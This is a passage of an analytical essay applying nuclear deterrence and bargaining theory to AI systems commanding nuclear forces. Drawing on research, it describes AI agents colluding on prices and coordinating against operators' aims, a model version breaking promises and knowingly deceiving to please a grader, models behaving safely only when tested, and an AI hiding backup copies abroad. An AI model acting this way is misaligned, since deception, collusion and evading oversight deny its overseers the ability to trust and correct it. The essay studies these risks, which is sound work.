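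Some of the peaceful endings would also be awkward for a government. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The copy working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up their users' orders. That may be a reasonable way to choose a programming language, but if agents in a nuclear command did the same, they would be deciding among themselves which of the state's orders to drop.

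This experiment does not show that AI factions form on their own, because people wrote the incompatible orders. A careful government could tell every agent about the others and name someone to settle disputes, but large organizations issue conflicting orders without noticing. A navy might tell one AI to keep its submarines silent to avoid detection and another to keep them in touch with headquarters to receive a launch order, and each AI would see the other undoing its work.

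A state might set two AIs to check each other, but this works only if they stay independent. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market and told each to maximize its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny when they had no direct way to communicate. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found conformity and collusion-like coordination among agents that had no instructions to behave that way.

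Something similar has happened outside an experiment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together towards an aim their operators had not set. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Waltz expected Hitler's generals to refuse a suicidal order. If the agents in a nuclear command sided with each other rather than with the people in charge, perhaps none of them would refuse to carry out a bad decision.

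### Whether an AI faction would fire

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz considered a struggle for power among the rulers of a nuclear state and could not see why any of them would start using nuclear weapons. "Who would they aim at?" he asked. He thought soldiers with political ambitions would rather command troops and squadrons, which are more useful for taking or keeping power. He accepted that one side in a civil war might fire a warhead at the other's stronghold, but he called this a national tragedy, not an international one. He thought it the least likely of all imaginable uses of nuclear weapons to escalate, and expected the United States and the Soviet Union to step in with warnings.

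Waltz was writing about people, so applying his argument to AI is an inference, but much of it carries over. An AI faction that wanted control of the command would do better to shut its rivals out of the network than to bomb the computers they run on. The lockout would be quicker and would leave the command undamaged for the winner. The copies in Anthropic's experiment fought by locking each other out.

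His question has a better answer for AI than for people, though. Human contenders for power usually need to be in the same country, and often in the same city. An AI faction on a submarine could destroy its rivals in a data center thousands of miles away without harming itself. If it had lost contact with the network, it could not lock them out instead. Such a strike could also draw in other countries. Foreign satellites would detect the launch before anyone could be sure where the missile was going, and another nuclear state might have only minutes to decide whether it was the target.

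Waltz's point about troops may not hold either. A general who wants power can use soldiers, but an AI that runs only the nuclear forces has no other physical force. It could threaten its own government with a nuclear strike if anyone tried to replace it. The government might doubt the threat, but by Waltz's reasoning even a small chance of a strike is enough to deter.

His argument is weakest against a faction that is not seeking power. Suppose the copy on the submarine continues to receive no messages, detects what seem to be distant explosions, and becomes convinced that its country is under attack. A message then arrives ordering it to stand down. If the copy believes that the enemy has captured headquarters, it has a reason to ignore the message, and it already has a list of foreign targets. If it fired, it would do so because it thought this was its duty. Saddam Hussein's officers could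 have come to the same conclusion in 1991 if they had lost contact with Baghdad.

A government could require the copy on the submarine to get a second agent's consent before firing, but then an attack that cut the link between them would also prevent retaliation. It could instead tell the copy to wait for more evidence, but an AI in charge of land-based missiles may not have time to wait. If a rival learned that one part of the command had locked out another, it might see a brief chance to destroy those missiles before anyone could launch them. Knowing this, the agents still in control of the missiles would have a reason to fire first.

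## Whether its goals would make it careful and deterrable

Waltz thought fear of retaliation could restrain rulers as different as Amin, Qaddafi and the Iranian ayatollahs, because each wanted a country he could go on ruling. Waltz could take that wish for granted, since people who reach the top of a government nearly always want to stay alive and in power, whatever else they believe. But an AI in command of nuclear weapons would have whatever goals its training had produced, and its developers could be wrong about what those were. A "goal" here is an outcome the AI reliably steers events towards, whether or not it feels anything about it.

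Greater intelligence would not by itself make a commander careful or deterrable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent commander might therefore pursue a bad aim extremely well. This danger differs from the failures of many of the organizations Sagan studied, which pursued sensible aims badly.

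### When a measure replaces the purpose

Human organizations also end up serving the wrong aim. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The Department of Labor held that Balchen's time in Antarctica had interrupted the five years' continuous residence he needed for American citizenship. The rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the country, but the officials used it against a man who had been away on an American expedition.

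Steven Kerr, a management scholar, pointed out in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) that people often drift from the official goal because someone rewards them for doing something else. American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once they had won. Soldiers in Vietnam went home when their tour ended, whether or not the war had been won, so they had more reason to stay out of trouble than to win. The programmer at Ignalina who planted a virus to earn a safety bonus was responding to the same kind of misdirected reward.

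A similar failure occurs in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the classic demonstration, in a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program still dodged the enemies competently, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

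This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, but reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same points on every training level, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which of the two they intended.

In CoinRun, the fault became rarer when the researchers put the coin in random places on some training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position fairly little was enough. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that came to pursue the coin by continuing to learn on the altered levels, where it got no information about rewards.

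In both CoinRun and Merton's case, a stand-in matches the intended purpose under ordinary conditions, and good performance hides the difference until conditions change. But the officials in the Balchen case could have said what the residence rule was for, and Balchen's friends could have appealed to that purpose. Kerr's soldiers knew that the army was supposed to win. The CoinRun agent had never acquired the intended goal, so no one could have reminded the agent of it.

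People also have desires that don't come from their employers. An officer whose every promotion depended on launching quickly would still want his family to live, which limits how much a bad incentive can affect his behavior. A trained system has no such limit unless training happens to create one.

### Models that act for the grader

Unlike the CoinRun agent, today's language models can describe their designers' intentions. A model that already understands what "protect the country" means could adopt it as a goal more easily than an agent that has to infer the idea from the points it earns. But a model can understand the goal and still pursue something else, such as whatever earns a high score.

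Researchers call this second possibility reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. An AI that scored highly in a well-known boat-racing game by spinning in circles was reward-hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it, since it behaves as intended but for a reason its designers would not like.

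Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model working for its grader and a model working for its developers behave the same way whenever the grader and developers agree. Asking the model does not help much, because a capable one may recognize the question as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents said, for example, that the automated grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code the way its supposed grader preferred, the grader must have mattered more to it than the leadership did.

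The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capability training run that included no safety training. The documents covered users and an invented European law as well as the grader and the leadership. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The balance among those three changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority they had read about.

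In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The documents now said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
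|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it had seen any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late version cited the leadership's view that a broken commitment is a failure, but wrote that its work would probably be graded on whether the tests passed. It then wrote "This is explicit deception" and went ahead.

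These models knew the official goal, so in this respect they are more like Kerr's soldiers than like the CoinRun agent. The usual remedy for Kerr's problem is to reward the right thing, and that seemed to work here too, because promise-breaking fell to 9 percent when the model thought the grader wanted honesty. But the model was still trying to satisfy the grader, and its good behavior might not last once it concluded that nobody was grading, as Højmark and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

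The result warrants caution. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed them. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too light or too different to produce it. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, internally tracks how easy its training tasks are to exploit, and increasingly so as training goes on. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

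### How unintended goals spread in training

Training can strengthen a habit that nobody rewards, so long as the habit tends to accompany things that do earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows an equation that George Price developed for natural selection. For a trait that anyone can see in the model's answers, the equation is

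Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *T* is the share of answers that show the trait, *s* is 1 for an answer that shows it and 0 otherwise, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers show the trait, and one step makes those answers 10 percent more likely on average because they are often correct. The covariance is 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.3, or 0.03, so the share of answers showing the trait rises to 33 percent. If no answers show the trait, the covariance is zero and the step does not make it more common.

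Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model from Alibaba. They gave it arithmetic problems with four answer choices and a hint from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. When it was right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. This makes sense because following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. But the researchers never rewarded agreement itself, and after only 100 training steps the model had learned to agree with the hint instead of calculating the answer.

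*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 318 training runs. How common a behavior was before reinforcement learning helped predict how common it would be afterwards, but the forecast improved when the researchers also considered how much the reward favored the behavior.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing its symptoms. The researchers checked the framework against several training methods and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as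 seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* helps explain this with a simpler mathematical model. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are ten kinds, but only ten if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader rewards applies to every task, so it can get up to 10,000 in either case. In the essay's simulations, even a habit that was very rare at the start became dominant if the training was varied enough. This result depends on the habit giving some advantage and carrying over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The model also leaves out ways that learning the tricks might help the habit, and the essay warns against taking its details too seriously.

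If the prediction is right, variety has opposite effects on two faults. Variety taught the CoinRun agent to look for the coin, because running to the right stopped earning points. But it would not penalize a model that correctly works out what each grader wants, because that model earns full points from every grader.

### One alarm, three goals

A nuclear command trained on exercises could have either fault. Suppose a state trains its command AI on thousands of simulated attacks, each confirmed by several sensors. A launch within five minutes of the first alarm scores 100 points, and a launch after ten minutes, when the ground radars have reported, scores 50. Promptness is an obvious thing to score because it is easy to measure and a force that responds too slowly may not deter anyone. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the general case, in which an automated scorer checks only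 whether the AI completed the task and so rewards the same action in every situation.

The AI learns to launch in under five minutes every time. Its developers are satisfied and connect it to real missiles. One night a single satellite reports five missiles, and the radars will need ten minutes to confirm or rule out an attack. The AI correctly estimates a 5 percent chance that the attack is real.

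If the superintelligence acquired the intended goal, which is to protect the country and retaliate only against a real attack, it would wait. Launching now has a 95 percent chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. If it waits, there is a 5 percent chance that the country loses some land-based missiles, but its submarines could still retaliate.

Now suppose the AI learned to launch as soon as possible after an alarm. Every alarm in training was real, so this goal led to the same behavior as the intended one. The AI still estimates a 5 percent chance of attack, and would report that figure honestly if an officer asked. But the estimate doesn't affect what it does. It picks the missiles that can leave soonest and orders the launch, and better reasoning would only help it do this faster.

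Finally, suppose it learned to get a high score. Every exercise it has seen rewarded launching, so it launches too. The state might have added exercises in which the alarm is false, where waiting scores 100 and launching scores nothing. This would probably correct the AI that had only learned to launch after alarms, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The score-seeking AI would instead estimate which kind of exercise it was in. Waiting scores 50 in an exercise that rewards launching, so if *x* is the chance that this is one, launching is worth 100*x* points on average and waiting 50*x* + 100(1 − *x*). Launching is better whenever *x* is above two-thirds.

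If the alarm is not part of an exercise, nobody is keeping score and both choices earn nothing, so the AI can ignore that possibility however likely it is. The faint alarm might remind it of the exercises that reward waiting, and then it would wait, as its developers hoped. A more vivid false alarm could lead it to launch. Recognizing the test tape behind the Tampa alarm would have reassured officers, but it would lead an AI of this kind to conclude that it was in an exercise, and the AI might then fire real missiles to earn points.

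A reward-seeker might also behave well. *Physics of RL* points out that, with no grader present, it could do what a good grader would reward if there were one. It might also behave well because it expects a commission to judge its decision afterwards. A state could hardly rely on either possibility, but they show that reward-seeking need not end badly.

The state would struggle to find out in advance which of the three goals it had installed. Before the false alarms were added to the exercises, all three AIs had perfect records. Afterwards, the score-seeker could match the loyal one by learning which alarms were false. In four controlled experiments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models learned hidden shortcuts, including appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. The developers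 could look for such shortcuts with the method Højmark and colleagues used, but they would first have to suspect the right rival goal.

### What could deter a commander with the wrong goal

Fear of retaliation might still restrain an AI whose goals did not include its state's survival. Bostrom argued in the same paper that AIs with very different final goals would want many of the same things to help achieve them, including their own continued existence and resources. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would need computers and electricity, and a nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories and kill the people who maintain them. A rival might therefore deter the AI without knowing its goals, because an attack on a whole country destroys much of what almost any goal requires.

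This is a good argument, and for many kinds of AI it could support Waltz's first premise, that whoever decides on nuclear use has something to lose. But such an AI would protect its own country less than Waltz expected a human ruler to. An AI that feared for its data centers would avoid starting a war that threatened them, but it might give up a city to save them, and an enemy that discovered this could demand the city.

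The argument also fails in some cases, because deterrence depends on what the decision-maker would lose, and an AI can lose much less than its country. In the earlier example of Waltz's reasoning, a 0.1 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter because the decision-maker's loss was 1,000 times the gain.

Unlike Kennedy, an AI may have *backups elsewhere*. Suppose an AI has hidden a copy of itself abroad and is 99 percent sure that the copy would survive a war and could carry on its work. Its expected loss if its rival retaliates falls from 1,000 times the gain to ten times, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. The rival could threaten the backup too, but would first have to find it and might have to attack a neutral country. Hidden backups would protect a reckless AI much as hidden warheads protect a small nuclear power. They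 would do less for an AI that needed working factories and a living economy as well as its own survival.

An AI may also have *goals indifferent to cities* and to anything else that retaliation could destroy. The AI that learned to launch promptly after an alarm is an example. Once it has launched within five minutes, it has fully achieved its goal, and nothing that happens later can undo that. Its loss from retaliation is zero, so even certain retaliation would not deter it. Its rival could only try to avoid setting off an alarm. Such an AI might be peaceful before an alarm, which would make deterrence appear to be working.

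A short horizon has a similar effect on an AI that does care about losses. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is doing now. If scoring ends five minutes after an alarm and the enemy's missiles take thirty minutes to arrive, the destruction comes too late to affect the AI's reward. Hitler in 1945 also had no future to protect, but Waltz could expect generals to stop obeying a doomed ruler. An AI with a short horizon would not be doomed, so its subordinates would see nothing in its situation to make them disobey.

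Since an enemy's threats would not work on such an AI, its own government might try giving it something to lose. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources, and withholding it if developers notice the AI acting dangerously. A high score takes almost no resources to give, so a government could promise its command AI the maximum score for every hour in which the AI launched nothing without radar confirmation.

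In the calculation above, this would favor waiting, provided the AI believed the promise and the reward arrived soon enough for it to care. However, an AI that earns the full reward by never launching might not retaliate against a real attack. The government would have to reward retaliation as well, which requires someone to judge afterwards whether the attack was real, and a nuclear war might leave nobody to do that. The threat to withhold the reward also depends on people noticing the danger in time, and a launch order takes only moments to send.

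One advantage of a short horizon is that an AI that cares only about the current task has little reason to spend years preparing to seize power. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that one copy of such an AI could adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. An AI with long-term plans would have more to lose in a nuclear war, so it might be easier for a rival to deter. It would also have a reason to hide its plans from its own government and to store a backup somewhere safe before acting on them.

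## Whether fully rational rivals could still go to war

Suppose two nuclear rivals have eliminated every fault Sagan described. Each command acts as one agent, wants what its state wants, notices everything it could and fires only on a valid order. Both understand how much a nuclear war would destroy. If faulty organizations are the only reason Waltz's argument might fail to deliver a lasting peace, these two rivals should never fight.

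In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could still make fully rational rivals fight. He was partly challenging Waltz, who had written in 1959 that war occurs because no higher authority prevents it. The lack of such an authority explains why states are able to fight, but not why rational ones would, since both sides could agree on roughly the outcome they expect from a war and avoid the destruction.

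### The bargain that should exist

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The range of such splits widens as war becomes more costly. Once war costs each state more than $50, both would rather get nothing than fight. Nuclear war would usually be far beyond that point, so the example restates Waltz's argument. The example assumes that neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide what they are quarrelling over.

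### Why rational states can miss it

A state usually knows more than its rival about its own forces and about how much it is willing to suffer. Suppose one state thinks there is a four in five chance that war would cost its rival $40, and a one in five chance that it would cost only $20. If the state demands $70, the rival will accept either way. If it demands $90, the rival will accept if war would cost it $40, but will otherwise fight. The larger demand brings in $78 on average, compared with a certain $70, so a rational state makes it and runs a 20 percent risk of war.

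The rival could say that its cost is $20, but it would say so whether or not that were true, so the other state will ignore the claim. Fearon similarly proves that, in a simple bargaining game, letting the rival talk first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the demanding state does not choose its demand at random. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan knew better than Russia how good the Japanese army had become. Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan could have spoiled its plan by explaining how it expected to win.

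Nuclear weapons greatly weaken this cause of war. If war would cost the demanding state $1,000 instead of $20, the $90 demand loses $118 on average, so the state asks for $70 and gets it. That supports Waltz's claim that leaders who are unsure of their rival will hold back when a mistake could ruin them.

Rational states with the same information should agree on who would probably win. Real states often disagree, and Fearon suspected that bounded rationality might explain this better than secrets do. States that reasoned well about a rival's hidden strength would lower their own estimate of victory when the rival stood firm, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. A superintelligence might well do better, which would remove one cause of war that Waltz's critics would blame on human limits.

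A harder problem is that rivals may be unable to commit to keeping their promises. Two gunslingers may each prefer living in peace to a duel and still shoot the other in the back given the chance, because neither can bind himself not to. If each state in the $100 example had a 90 percent chance of winning by striking first, a first strike would be worth $70 to either, and no division of $100 gives both $70. Fearon doubted that leaders had ever faced such a stark choice, even in July 1914, and thought that first-strike advantages make war more likely mainly by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would accept. Second-strike forces, which can retaliate after an attack, remove most of the advantage of striking first.

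The last cause is a prize that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found this less convincing, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to share out construction contracts. But Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that whoever loses the draw has no reason to accept the result unless something binds them to it. So when a prize is hard to divide, the underlying problem is often, again, that the rivals can't commit to keeping a promise.

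### A preventive war without a biased general

A rising state's promises are especially hard to believe. Suppose two states dispute a region worth 1 a year forever, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before. The region is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, in total. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 20 percent chance next year. The winner keeps the region for good, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*.

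War now is worth 0.8 × 10 − *c*, or 8 − *c*. The value of peace depends on what the declining state can get next year. It could fight then, which would be worth 2 − *c*, or give up the region and get nothing. The rising state will have no reason to offer more than the better of those two. The most it can do to buy peace is to hand over the whole region this year, so peace is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 2 − *c*).

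The declining state attacks if 8 − *c* is larger than this, which is true whenever *c* is below 7.

| Cost of war, *c* | Value of war now | Highest value of peace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Attack |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 20 | −12 | 1 | Peace |

(Fearon's printed formula would put the limit at 52 for these numbers, because it lets the rising state demand more than the whole region.)

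War is still wasteful here. If *c* is 3 for both states, a permanent split that gave the declining state 60 percent of the region would be worth 6 to it, compared with 5 for war now. The split would be worth 4 to the rising state, compared with −1 for war now, so both should accept it. But next year the declining state could no longer gain anything by fighting, so the rising state could demand the declining state's 60 percent and get it. The declining state expects this, so it attacks now.

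Nobody in this scenario is biased, misinformed or disobedient, so preventive war doesn't require the military preference for it that Sagan documented, though such a preference would make it more likely. The declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once it was weaker, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

Waltz's claim also holds, because the prospect of a large enough loss prevents the attack. If nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, and the war's other losses are small, a chance of retaliation just above 0.7 percent is enough to prevent it. The danger is greatest while the rising state has nothing to retaliate with, which is also when Waltz thought a preventive strike was fairly safe for the attacker.

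Something like this happened in 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one. He also notes a remedy from older European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains to give them less reason to attack.

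### A rival close to superintelligence

A state that watched a rival approach superintelligence might expect to lose far more than a region. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, warns of a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI finds the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoots down whatever they fire. The loser would then have no second-strike force and could not refuse any demand. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this case and finds that the problem of promises is the more serious one, because a state with that much power could break any earlier treaty without being punished. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because satellites can show how large a data center is but not what the AI inside it can do.

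Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would also lead to the attacker's ruin. A worried state would start by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly disrupt the training, openly attack the cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. If every government expects this, none should see a point in racing for a monopoly. To keep the standoff from escalating, they recommend that states make clear in advance which steps they would take, build data centers away from cities, and let AI inspectors report only whether a site is training a dangerous model.

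MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage stops the rival's project, whereas retaliation gains the victim nothing. But a saboteur has to act first and guess how far the rival has got. In the calculation above, attacking is worthwhile when the attacker loses little by it, and easy sabotage reduces that loss. MAIM could therefore replace one large preventive war with a series of small preventive attacks, and it would stay safe only if the victims did not hit back hard.

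In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the idea on a case where the United States leads and China is worried, and divides it into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack hard enough to delay the project by six months, and if it attacked, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. All three claims must hold for the idea to work, and multiplying his estimates puts the chance of that at about 25 percent, though the estimates are one person's guesses.

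Delaney also collects objections to the idea, one of which is that it has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, an AI project can grow a little each month, so its rival may never have an obvious moment to act. He answers that vagueness can also deter, as when Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets. China might also hold back for fear of escalation, or because it expects to catch up soon after. The United States might think the threat is a bluff, or carry on in buried or scattered data centers.

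Another objection, which bears directly on Waltz, is that even an early superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power, because command systems can stay off any network and dozens of warheads might survive. The declining state would then lose less by waiting. If its chance of winning fell from 80 to 75 percent, instead of to 20 percent, it would attack only if *c* were below 2.5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the risks of such a race, but also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. A secure second-strike force thus reduces the incentive to attack in two ways, by increasing the damage an attacker would suffer now and by limiting what the other side can demand later.

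Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that the leading state would lose control of its AI, and this danger gives a rival a much stronger reason to attack. Suppose the declining state believes there is a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster next year that would mean a loss of 1,000 for it, and that only a successful attack would prevent the disaster. It would then attack whenever *c* was below 79. If retaliation also meant a loss of 1,000, the state would attack despite a nearly 8 percent chance of retaliation. Without the fear of disaster, a 0.7 percent chance was enough to deter it. A government with such beliefs could be as sensitive to costs as Waltz wished and still start a war between nuclear powers. But the same disaster would threaten its rival, which would therefore also have a reason to slow down.

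### Threats that leave something to chance

Fearon's theory also makes nuclear threats look weak. If both sides would lose far more in a nuclear war than any ordinary dispute is worth, a rational state will give way rather than start one, and its rival knows this. Perfect organizations would only make this weakness clearer.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still threaten to do something that *might* lead to one, without fully controlling whether it does. Suppose a disputed island is worth 5 to the state defending it and 1 to the state that wants it, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each. Nobody will believe that the defender would start a war to keep the island. But it might well put its forces on alert if that carried a 0.3 percent risk of war, which is an expected loss of 3 for each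 side. That is less than the island is worth to the defender but more than it is worth to the challenger, so the challenger should leave the island alone.

The risk has to be real to deter. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe from someone who would drown too, but a person who starts rocking the boat creates a real chance that both will drown. In a crisis the danger comes from false alarms, panic and misread intentions, and Schelling observed that these act as a kind of deterrent whether or not anyone intends it. He did not recommend them, and he wrote elsewhere about how to keep an accident from turning into a war. But some of the untidiness that Sagan found in American nuclear operations may have helped protect American allies by making any crisis dangerous for the Soviet Union to start.

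A state with perfectly controlled forces would lose some of this leverage. Its alerts would carry no risk of accidents, so raising one would not frighten a rival. This matters little for deterring an attack on the homeland, where a rival has to fear deliberate retaliation anyway, but it matters more for the island. Some danger would remain if the rival's forces were imperfectly controlled or if either side could misjudge how the other would react. Otherwise, the defender would have to create the risk on purpose.

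Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a war if a certain number comes up. The box keeps running until the other side complies. Too large a risk would defeat the purpose, because war might start before the other side had time to comply. A 1 percent weekly risk adds up to about 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year.

An AI could set such a risk very precisely. But the box frightens people only if its owner cannot stop it, and a command with perfect control can stop anything it has not put beyond its own reach. To regain this means of pressure, it would have to give up some control, and with it some of the safety that was the reason for having the AI. It could also pretend that its control was worse than it is, but its rival would expect this and probably discount whatever it said.

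It is hard to say whether it would be bad for states to lose the ability to pressure rivals by raising the risk of unintended nuclear war. Aggressors can use this tactic as well as defenders, and if neither side could, there might be more fights over islands but a smaller chance of nuclear war.

### Whether advanced AIs could bind themselves

Secrets and weak promises can lead governments to war partly because nobody can look inside a government and see what it intends. An AI might allow that kind of inspection. Clifton suggests that two AIs could exchange copies of themselves and inspect them until each was satisfied about what the other knew and had committed to do. Or they could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the worked case, such a successor could hold the rising state to the 60 percent split, so the declining state would have no reason to attack.

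In theory, two players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if each submits a program that reads the other's code, cooperates if it matches its own and betrays otherwise. When both submit this program, neither can gain by switching to a different one. The agents in Anthropic's version of the game could talk but not read each other's code, and they all betrayed each other.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this to players with secrets. In its example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other side could exploit in a sneak attack. The country therefore keeps them out, and war can follow. A nuclear power has much the same problem with its submarines, since the best way to prove that they would survive an attack is to show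 where they are. The paper proves that if each side can disclose its secrets only to a counterpart that is verifiably bound not to exploit them, then outcomes that waste nothing are possible in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own plan.

The conditions are demanding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities, and they present the result as an upper limit on cooperation. Even if a peaceful equilibrium exists, the players may not find it. Two AIs might each commit to accepting no less than $60 of the $100, expecting the other to give way. Better technology for making commitments would not help them, because both commitments would already be sincere. Clifton suggests that AIs could agree on a fallback procedure for such clashes. Two nuclear commands would badly need such a procedure if each had locked in a threat to strike unless the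 other withdrew.

Partial improvements could make matters worse, because an AI that can make its threats believable but can't yet prove its peaceful intentions may threaten more often. Clifton also worries about preferences that would make an AI less averse to war, such as a taste for risk or a spiteful desire for the other side to suffer losses. Training that rewards an AI for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well itself, could produce such spite, and war games are an obvious way to train a military AI.

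States are least likely to have these remedies while one of them is pulling ahead, which is when they would need them most. The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before the ability to inspect a rival's AI or build a trustworthy successor, and making an AI easier to inspect might take time that neither side feels it can spare. A cruder remedy may be possible sooner. Delaney mentions that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would want to bind itself so firmly, and China would still need a way to verify that the AI had the rule.
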